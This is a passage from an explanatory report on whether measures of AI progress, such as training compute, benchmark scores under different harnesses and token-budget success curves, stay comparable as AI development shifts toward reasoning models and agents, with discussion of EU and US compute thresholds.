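# Which measures of AI progress stay comparable when the way AI is built changes

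## What it takes for a measure of AI progress to stay comparable

A measure of AI progress, or indicator, is a quantity that people track over time as evidence of how capable AI systems are. Examples include the amount of computation used to train a system (training compute), its score on a standard set of tasks (a benchmark), and the change in what workers produce once they have access to it. Forecasters project these numbers into the future. Companies consult them when deciding whether a new model needs stronger safeguards, and the European Union has written training compute into its AI Act. These uses all compare numbers from different dates, and the comparisons are misleading if the numbers measure different things.

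That happens easily in AI, because developers keep changing their main way of getting better systems, the development paradigm.

### How AI has improved

For about a decade, AI improved mostly through larger pretraining runs. In pretraining, a developer exposes a neural network to billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, attributes most of the decade's advances to larger training runs. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that these runs grew steadily, about fivefold a year, from 2020 to 2024. Then, late in 2024, reports from unnamed employees of leading labs suggested that pretraining well beyond the size of GPT-4,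 OpenAI's 2023 model, had brought only modest gains.

Shortly before those reports, on September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, meaning a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good outputs and penalises bad ones. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that results improved with more reinforcement learning and with more inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. The full o1 model solved 74% with one attempt at each problem. The same model reached 83% by taking the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function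 re-ranked 1,000 attempts.

According to a rule of thumb in the Forethought essay, ten times the inference compute is equivalent to about five times the pretraining compute (0.7 orders of magnitude), but the ratio varies a lot by task. Extra inference helps most on tasks whose answers can be checked objectively, as in much of mathematics and programming.

Developers then turned to agents. An agent is a model inside a scaffold (also called a harness), software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It can, for example, run a program, read the error message and try again. Developers can also set many copies of a model to work on one task, or let one model try many times. OpenAI had already shown that more attempts can raise a score. On the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, a version of o1 scored 213 points with the permitted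 50 submissions per problem and 362, above the gold-medal line, with 10,000.

Developers still use older methods of improving AI alongside newer ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, credits both pretraining and reinforcement learning. An indicator that tracks only one method will therefore miss what the others contribute.

### The same model, scored twice

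ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions an AI needs with the number people needed on first exposure, and 100% means the AI finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran it in two harnesses and at several settings of reasoning effort. The standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, with the cost of each run:

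| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

In the standard harness, raising the effort from medium to maximum adds 24 points, while changing the harness adds between 36 and 60. More effort also made the runs cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions. Effort per step and cost in dollars can therefore move in opposite directions, which is a reason for evaluators to state exactly which budget they held fixed.

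Many outlets then reported a false trend by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's from the adapter. At maximum effort in the standard harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still an enormous jump, and the headline of Constantin's article goes too far in giving the harness all the credit. But about 37 of the 92 percentage points in the popular comparison came with the change of set-up. OpenAI had shown the same effect with Sol in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how scores rose when OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and condensed conversations without changing the model.

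Gaps between scaffolds aren't always this wide. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the choice of scaffold changed the amount of text a model used per solved task up to 40-fold, but changed its success rate by no more than 8 percentage points. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage for two companies' own coding scaffolds over the simpler ones that METR, an evaluation group, uses by default. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a software-engineering test in one scaffold and 55.4% in another, while papers often report gains of 2 to 4 points as real advances. How closely model rankings match across scaffolds also varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) put that agreement at 0.15 on a test of web browsing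 and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of scientific reproduction, though the lower estimate is very uncertain. Evaluators can't tell in advance how closely the rankings will match on their benchmark, so they have to run more than one scaffold.

### What goes into a score

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a benchmark result as an accounting identity. In a slightly simpler form it reads:

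score = f(ability; test version, scaffold, budget, judge) + error

Ability is what people want to measure but can't observe directly, and it may well have several dimensions. The test version is the exact set of tasks, which maintainers sometimes revise. The scaffold includes prompts, tools and memory, and the budget may limit text, attempts, time or money. The judge is the program, person or model that decides whether an answer is correct. Error is random variation in the score. The difference between two scores from different dates tracks ability only if the test version, scaffold, budget and judge stayed the same, or if the analyst has corrected for what changed.

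CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers from the papers' own code and data, shows how hard the correcting can be. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, from December 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark team's standard scaffold, and 78% in Claude Code, the agent software of the model's developer, Anthropic. The team then checked the failures by hand, accepted eight answers that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected, and dropped one impossible task, which raised the 78% to 95%. The grading faults had hardly mattered when the best agents scored around 20%, and they became apparent only once an agent was good enough to run into them.

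The effect of using Claude Code varies by model, so it can't be measured once and subtracted from every later score. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the older Opus 4.1 at 42% in Claude Code and 51% in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher than Opus 4.1 in Claude Code but 9 points lower in CORE-Agent. Even so, this benchmark was at the top of the range for agreement between scaffolds.

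Keeping the set-up fixed avoids the need for a correction but introduces a different distortion. The CORE-Bench team suggests, as one hypothesis, that the detailed instructions in its old scaffold helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that a fixed budget can also understate newer models by a growing margin, since they make better use of a large one. The alternative is to let each model work in the set-up that suits it best, which measures the model and its scaffold as a package. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, point out that evaluators almost never run models from after September 2024 in scaffolds from before then, so no statistical method can separate model improvements from scaffold improvements on agent benchmarks. Either choice can be defended for a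 given purpose, but switching between them in the middle of a trend is much harder to defend.

### Invariance, saturation and linking

Psychologists, who have worked on this problem for decades, say a test has measurement invariance when a given score means the same ability in different groups or periods. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of bias tests in several languages, states that two versions of a test yield comparable scores only if both measure the same thing. Psychologists usually worry about tests that are unfair to a group, such as non-native speakers who score lower than equally able native speakers.

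With AI, the groups are different models or generations of models, and we have good reason to doubt that they are alike. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) uses the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Developers fine-tune their models to different degrees on different data, so a model that is strong on law can have a higher average score than another model despite being much worse at chemistry, and the average hides that weakness.

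Meng and colleagues tested for this violation across the arrival of reasoning models. They used 1,055 competitive-programming problems that people had labelled easy, medium or hard, and 66 models that wrote their solutions directly, without a scaffold. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, then checked whether the later models solved more of the hard ones than that ability predicted. Under their most cautious assumptions, the later models solved about 25% of the hard problems, compared with a predicted 18%, so equal ability on the easier problems meant something slightly different before and after September 2024. The gap is modest, however, and a separate analysis of METR's agent data found that most of the apparent tilt toward harder tasks there arose only because models had run out of room to improve on the easy ones. The programming result rests on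 one benchmark and doesn't carry over to agents on long tasks.

A test is saturated when scores have little room left to rise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces this in MMLU. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 reached 43.9% in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, followed by GPT-4o at 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 at 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93%, and small differences near that ceiling may be noise. Flat scores near the top of a saturated test are not evidence that progress has slowed. A test that every model fails also can't show which models are better.

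When a test saturates, researchers replace it with a harder one, and the trend breaks unless someone links the two. Linking puts the scores of both tests on one scale, using systems that took both or tasks that appear in both. With enough overlap, this is routine. Costa tried it for MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using the six systems in his record that had scores on both. In plain percentages, a gain of one point on the old test corresponded to about 1.3 points on the new one. On a log-odds scale, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%, the relation was close to one for one. Whether progress seems to speed up at the changeover therefore depends partly on the scale the analyst picks, and six systems are too few to settle the question. Costa estimates that it would take about 23 to detect a distortion of 10%.

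Fast progress makes such overlap scarce. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games was 0.51% at the test's launch in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. By September it was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter. When a test goes from nearly impossible to nearly finished in six months, few systems score in the middle of its range, where scores are needed to make a link.

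### Kinds of indicator, and what to ask of each

Some indicators count inputs, mainly the computation used in training. Others record performance on tests, as a score at a stated budget, an index built from many benchmarks, or a time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI can complete. A third kind compares that performance with what human experts achieve under stated conditions, and a fourth measures effects on output, employment and the speed of research. These categories overlap. A time horizon, for instance, is measured in the hours a human expert needs. Developers know the inputs before the model exists, but inputs are the least informative about what it can do. The effects are what people ultimately care about, but they appear last. Test results come between the two, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release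 do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in real conditions.

Four questions apply to every one of these measures.

1. Does its unit depend on how developers build AI? A count of training operations does, and it loses some of its meaning once capability also comes from inference. Hours of human work do not.
2. Does the same value stand for the same ability before and after a change of paradigm? This is measurement invariance, and an indicator can fail here even if its unit has nothing to do with how AI is made.
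3. Can evaluators measure both old and new systems with it? If the old ones all score near zero and the new ones near the ceiling, or if nobody can obtain the data for one of the two groups, there is nothing to link.
4. How long before harm does it move, and how often would it mislead? Policymakers who act too early may impose measures that are useless or damaging, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. An indicator that gives early warning but raises many false alarms can be as hard to use as one that is accurate and late.

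## Training compute

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States adopted training compute as a measure because developers know it in advance and because, for most of the past decade, it was a fair guide to a model's capability. Developers still know it in advance, but it has become a weaker guide to capability because they now have several ways to improve a model that add very little training compute.

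### Counting the operations

Training a neural network takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. One addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The network itself consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, or word fragments. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the network makes its prediction and about four more when the training software works out the adjustment. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, that gives the standard estimate:

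training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network, so the estimate counts only the parameters each token uses. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token, so counting all of them would inflate the estimate about 23-fold.

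The second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the duration of the run, and the share of peak speed the chips achieve, typically 20% to 60%. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At an assumed 40% utilisation, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is plausible, since large runs usually last two to four months. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Legal thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so the measurement is good enough for an ordinary pretraining run.

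Training compute became a proxy for capability because of scaling laws, which are empirical curves relating compute to loss, the error a model makes when it predicts text. If developers increase parameters and data in the right proportion, loss falls smoothly over many orders of magnitude, and lower loss tends to go with better test results. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a chain from compute to loss to capability to risk, in which every link is imperfect. Capability can improve abruptly even when loss falls smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance rose sharply.

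A scaling law also holds for only one way of building models. When developers change the method, the same number of FLOP produces a model with a different level of ability.

### Where the legal lines are

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The EU also uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

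| Rule | Training compute | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Above $500 million a year | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Revoked in 2025 |

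Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to enforce the European rule by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market, and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The threshold it will use dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force.

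Proposals for an international agreement to limit AI differ far more on the compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name thresholds. Their thresholds for a ban range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference, and their thresholds for licensing or monitoring range from 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Better algorithms and effective compute

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, for instance with cleaner data or a better network design. Effective compute is an attempt to keep the count comparable in spite of this. It multiplies training compute by the efficiency gained since a reference year:

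effective compute = training compute × (yearly gain)^(years since the reference year)

If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP two years after the reference year has an effective compute of 10²⁶ × 3² = 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer using the reference year's methods would have needed nine times as many operations to get an equally capable model.

The trouble is that nobody knows the yearly gain at all well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one capability scale and then fitted this relation:

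capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* is algorithmic quality. The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Among the models with the highest *b* at each date, it fell by a factor of about 9 each year.

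The ranges around these figures are very wide, from 1 to 50 for the first and from 3 to 40 for the second. Much of the width comes from *k*. The Llama 2 models imply a gain of 4 times a year and the Llama 3.1 models one of 20, and Ho and colleagues distrust the second number without having found a good reason to throw it out. The older research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* had efficiency doubling every nine months, about 2.5 times a year. These differences compound quickly:

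| Yearly gain | Effective compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run after two years | FLOP then needed to match a 10²⁵ FLOP model from the reference year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (older research) | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times (assumed above) | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues, most capable models) | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 9 times (same work, best algorithms) | 8.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²³ |
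| 50 times (same work, top of the range) | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10²¹ |

If training becomes 6 times more efficient each year, a model that once needed 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP two years later, close to the 10²³ threshold that the EU uses for general-purpose models of any kind.

The change of paradigm creates a further problem for the estimate because the formula has no term for inference compute, so whatever training compute doesn't explain ends up in *b*. All the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 in this data were reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on inference compute. Some of the measured "algorithmic progress" therefore probably comes from using more inference compute. The formula also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to check.

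Effective compute tracks capability more closely than raw compute does, but it lacks raw compute's main advantage, which is that a developer can estimate it before training starts by multiplying parameters by tokens. Effective compute also requires an efficiency factor, and finding that takes experiments or scores from finished models. Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute would track risk better, but they reject it as a first filter because it is so much harder to measure.

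It isn't obvious whether a legal compute threshold should rise or fall as training becomes more efficient. A regulator who wants to catch every model above a fixed level of ability has to keep lowering it, while one who wants to watch only the frontier has to raise it, because frontier runs keep growing. The EU's legal test refers to "the most advanced models", which favours raising the threshold, and Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators could concentrate on the top 10 to 20 models.

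### Reinforcement learning and distillation

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Their advice was soon outdated. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, used roughly 20% of its compute after pretraining, and Erben and colleagues admit that they would not have predicted such a shift a year earlier.

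Reinforcement learning is legally easy to include in the total. The recitals of the EU's Act already count activities meant to improve a model before deployment, and California's statute also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Calculating the compute is harder, because the factor of 6 assumes that a model reads each token once and learns from it. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to produce the attempts it will learn from, and it may produce a great many. AlphaGo Zero, the program that Google's DeepMind trained to play Go in 2017, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and about 10¹¹ to learn from that move, so an estimate from the learning step alone would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

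Erben and colleagues propose counting any computation that directly updates the final model, plus any that generates training data that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's practice games would count, and abandoned experiments would not. To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let companies leave out minor techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. The stage that turned DeepSeek's model into a reasoning model made up about 20% of that model's total.

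Even exact counts of training compute would be hard to compare. The scaling laws came from pretraining, and a FLOP of reinforcement learning can improve a model much more, or much less, than a FLOP of pretraining. R1's reasoning improved far more from the last fifth of its compute than that share would suggest. Two models with the same total can therefore differ widely in ability because their developers divided it differently between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

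Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original developer had spent 80% of R1's total training compute and another company had spent the remaining 20% adding the reasoning ability, the second company would have used a quarter of the original amount and would not have taken on those obligations.

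Distillation also makes the total misleading. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student gains some of its ability from the teacher's training compute, which the student's own total leaves out. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data. Models once needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on the same test. The gain was specific to one kind of problem, and small models still seem to lack the flexibility of large ones, but the fine-tuning used only about 2% as much compute as the original training, so the total would hardly have changed. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency estimate for this reason.

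Erben and colleagues would count the operations a teacher model performs to guide one particular student, but not the teacher's own training. They would also exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse, though they acknowledge that the Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the things that count. Models assembled from existing ones are also hard to count. A mixture of experts built from ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each totals 10²⁶ FLOP, but it may be little better than its parts. They suggest using the largest single count in this case, and note that a developer could then hide FLOP by spreading them over many slightly smaller models. When a developer instead merges the parameters of several models into a single set, Erben and colleagues would add up the compute unique to each and count any shared base model once.

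### Inference after training and inside it

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote the Forethought essay on inference scaling, distinguishes between developers using the extra inference to run the finished model for customers and using it to train the next model. Legal thresholds work much better in one case than in the other.

Extra inference compute in deployment can make a model more capable after its training compute has been counted. Ord imagines a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP whose users raise its inference compute 10,000-fold. By the rule of thumb in his essay, four orders of magnitude of inference are worth 2.8 of pretraining, so the model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. That is well above the American thresholds, although the model's official count would be a tenth of the European threshold.

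Regulators could try to count inference compute too, but Ord sees a serious obstacle. Training compute belongs to a model, while inference compute depends on who is using the model and for what, so a threshold on dangerous objects would become a threshold on dangerous uses. He suggests a possible fix, which is to keep the high threshold and add a lower one, perhaps at 10²⁴, for models whose developers have trained them to benefit from long reasoning. No legislature seems to have tried this, and *Beyond Training* found no compute-threshold regime that attaches an obligation to inference.

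The second case works like AlphaGo Zero. The program searched thousands of possible continuations before each move, which made it much stronger than its network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of that search, and ran the search again with the improved network. After 40 days, the system with search reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength, while the best humans were in the low 3,000s. The network without search reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Much of the playing strength that had required heavy inference now came from the trained parameters.

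A developer could try the same with language models by letting one reason at length, training a successor to give the final answer directly, and repeating the cycle. Ord is unsure whether it would work, since the gains might level off early or each round might take too long. If it did, a compute count that included the inference would still include all this work, because it happens before release. Ord worried in February 2025 that a lab could complete several rounds without anyone outside knowing, because the EU's threshold led to oversight only once a company deployed a model. The Commission's guidelines have since narrowed that gap somewhat by treating a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others, or in ways that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps to train its successor could still fall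 outside the guidelines.

### How far inference can replace training

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked Ord's deployment case against public test results. He did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose governance team has drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would require declaration, approval and oversight. These limits would no longer serve their purpose if cheap inference could raise a small model to frontier performance.

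Ruiloba Portilla combined test results with estimates of training compute, grouped the models by training compute and tokens used, and averaged the ten best results in each group. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,300 tokens to reach a score of 70%, while models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. He estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or about 25 times as much, but his token figures give a ratio of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both ratios lie within the range of 10 to 100 that researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2023.

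A developer who stayed just under MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore match a model trained with ten times as much compute, on questions of this kind, by using 14 to 25 times the tokens. Matching a model of 10²⁷ FLOP would take three such tenfold steps, or 3,000 to 16,000 times the tokens, but the results suggest that scores would level off before then. Returns to extra tokens diminished in every release period he examined, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. He concludes that the thresholds remain workable but should leave a margin for what inference can add.

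There is less evidence for the lower threshold. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models in the next band up. None of the exchange rates he reports covers 10²² FLOP, where the draft's oversight would begin.

The exchange rate also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-120b with the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released on the same day and trained with about a ninth of the compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model had the advantage on harder tests. This slightly supports the use of thresholds, since most of the abilities that worry regulators are hard ones, but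 the evidence is limited to two models at two effort settings.

I'd put more weight on what the data leave out, if the question is whether thresholds are safe.

Each result comes from a single run of a test, so the analysis doesn't cover sampling many answers and keeping the best, as OpenAI did with o1. The tests lean towards science and other subjects with checkable answers, where inference compute helps most. The training figures for most closed models are outside estimates. The exchange rate compares different models, some newer than others, so better algorithms may account for part of it.

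The evidence for Ord's second case, in which a model generates reasoning for the next one to learn from, is circumstantial. Developers increasingly train small models on more data than would be optimal for training alone, which makes the models cheaper to run. Parameter counts have shrunk by almost half every year relative to that optimum. The cost of reaching a given score on one composite index has fallen about 73-fold a year by the median estimate, although other ways of averaging give figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Generating huge amounts of reasoning is therefore becoming cheap, but public data do not show whether laboratories are using it to train each successive model.

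### The case for a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of this. Heim and Koessler propose using compute to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, and then using evaluations of those models, rather than compute, to decide which safeguards they need. Some mistakes in the first step are acceptable if the evaluations are good and regulators have another way to reach models below the threshold, as the Commission does.

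Few measures are available as early as training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer has rough figures months ahead and a firm figure by the time it commits resources to the final run, days to two weeks before training starts. The run then typically takes two to six months. By Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate, renting the chips for 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and for 10²⁶ about $70 million, so most universities and small firms fell below the thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the alternative, testing every new model for dangerous capabilities, would burden start-ups most and waste thousands of evaluations on models that plainly lack them.

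Large runs are also hard to hide, since they occupy tens of thousands of chips for months and many people know about them. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm a reported figure, or to detect developers who get around a threshold by distillation or by splitting a run. Regulators can compare the parameter estimate with the hardware estimate, which would expose careless reporting but not false figures that are consistent with each other. Cloud companies could supply better evidence, but about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

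The filter is weakest against a model that stays under the training threshold and becomes dangerous through inference. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that the second stage, evaluation, can fail here too if evaluators test with a fixed amount of inference compute and users later use more. A training threshold therefore needs evaluations that state how much inference compute they used and include tests with large amounts.

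### Counting a whole company's compute

One way to avoid the difficulty of assigning operations to models is to count everything a company computes. The total would include computation for teacher and student models, synthetic data, failed experiments and inference, so nobody would have to decide where training ends.

Some rules already come close to this approach. The revoked American order required reports on computing clusters that had fast internal networks and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at that threshold performs 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Two of the treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would prohibit capacity above 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The revenue tests in California and New York also apply to the company, but they measure its size rather than its computing.

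However, the total has a large flaw as an indicator of capability, because it includes the compute used to serve customers. Ord's rough figures for a model of GPT-4's class are 10¹² parameters, 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Training takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An answer takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so 30 billion answers take as much compute as training. A popular chatbot would raise the total without making any model more capable, and a secretive laboratory with few customers could look harmless by comparison.

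Breaking the total down into training, research and customer use would remove that flaw, but it would bring back the boundary disputes that the total was meant to avoid. The total would also miss compute used by others. A company that trains on a rival's outputs benefits from operations run in the rival's data centre, and anyone can run an openly released model on their own chips. The total also wouldn't account for algorithmic efficiency, which lets developers achieve more with 10²⁶ operations each year.

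Company compute is better suited to measuring how much a developer could attempt next. A laboratory that doubles its research computing can run more experiments and generate more training data, however it builds its models. Neither training compute nor company compute can replace a test of a particular model's ability that states the inference budget.

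## Performance at a stated inference budget and agent setup

An evaluator has to stop a test at some point, usually after a set number of tokens, turns or minutes. A model that was close to an answer when the test stopped gets the same zero as one that was stuck. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore propose replacing the single score with a curve showing the share of tasks solved against the number of tokens used.

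### Success as a curve

To draw the curve, the evaluator gives every attempt a large budget and records how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. Then, for any smaller budget *t*:

success(*t*) = attempts with a correct answer within *t* tokens ÷ all attempts

One long attempt gives a result for every smaller budget, so evaluators don't have to rerun the test at each one. This assumes the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit, which may be wrong if it is given the limit and adjusts its work to fit. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

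Suppose model A solves 30% of a benchmark's tasks with 100,000 tokens and gains 5 percentage points with every tenfold increase in tokens, while model B starts at 15% and gains 15 points each time.

| Token budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30% | 15% |
| 1 million | 35% | 30% |
| 10 million | 40% | 45% |
| 100 million | 45% | 60% |

The curves cross at about 3.2 million tokens. If B is the newer model, an evaluator who stops both models at 1 million tokens will report a decline of 5 points, and one who stops both at 10 million will report an advance of 5 points. Matching the budgets therefore doesn't settle the ranking, and Costa warns that a fixed budget can change the order of systems as well as understate their performance. Matching is still necessary, because testing A at 1 million tokens and B at 10 million would show a rise of 10 points, part of which comes from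 the larger budget.

The left side of the curve is the better guide to what someone with little money could do with a model, and the right side to what a well-funded company or hacking group could do.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

In AISI's main study, published in June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues ran three successive Claude Opus models from Anthropic (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three GPT models from OpenAI (5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity benchmarks brought the total to 12 models. In the main experiment, each of the six models made ten attempts at each of 398 tasks, five with feedback on its answers and five without, for a total of 23,880 attempts.

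All six models used the same simple scaffold, in which a model reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats. Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, except on the cybersecurity tests, which allowed 50 or 100 million. Once a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier turns. This method, called context compaction, let the model keep working beyond the amount of text it can hold at once. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a separate model ended the attempt if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

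| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Largest budget tested | Average gain above the usual range | Models still improving at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Four of six, some only with or only without feedback |
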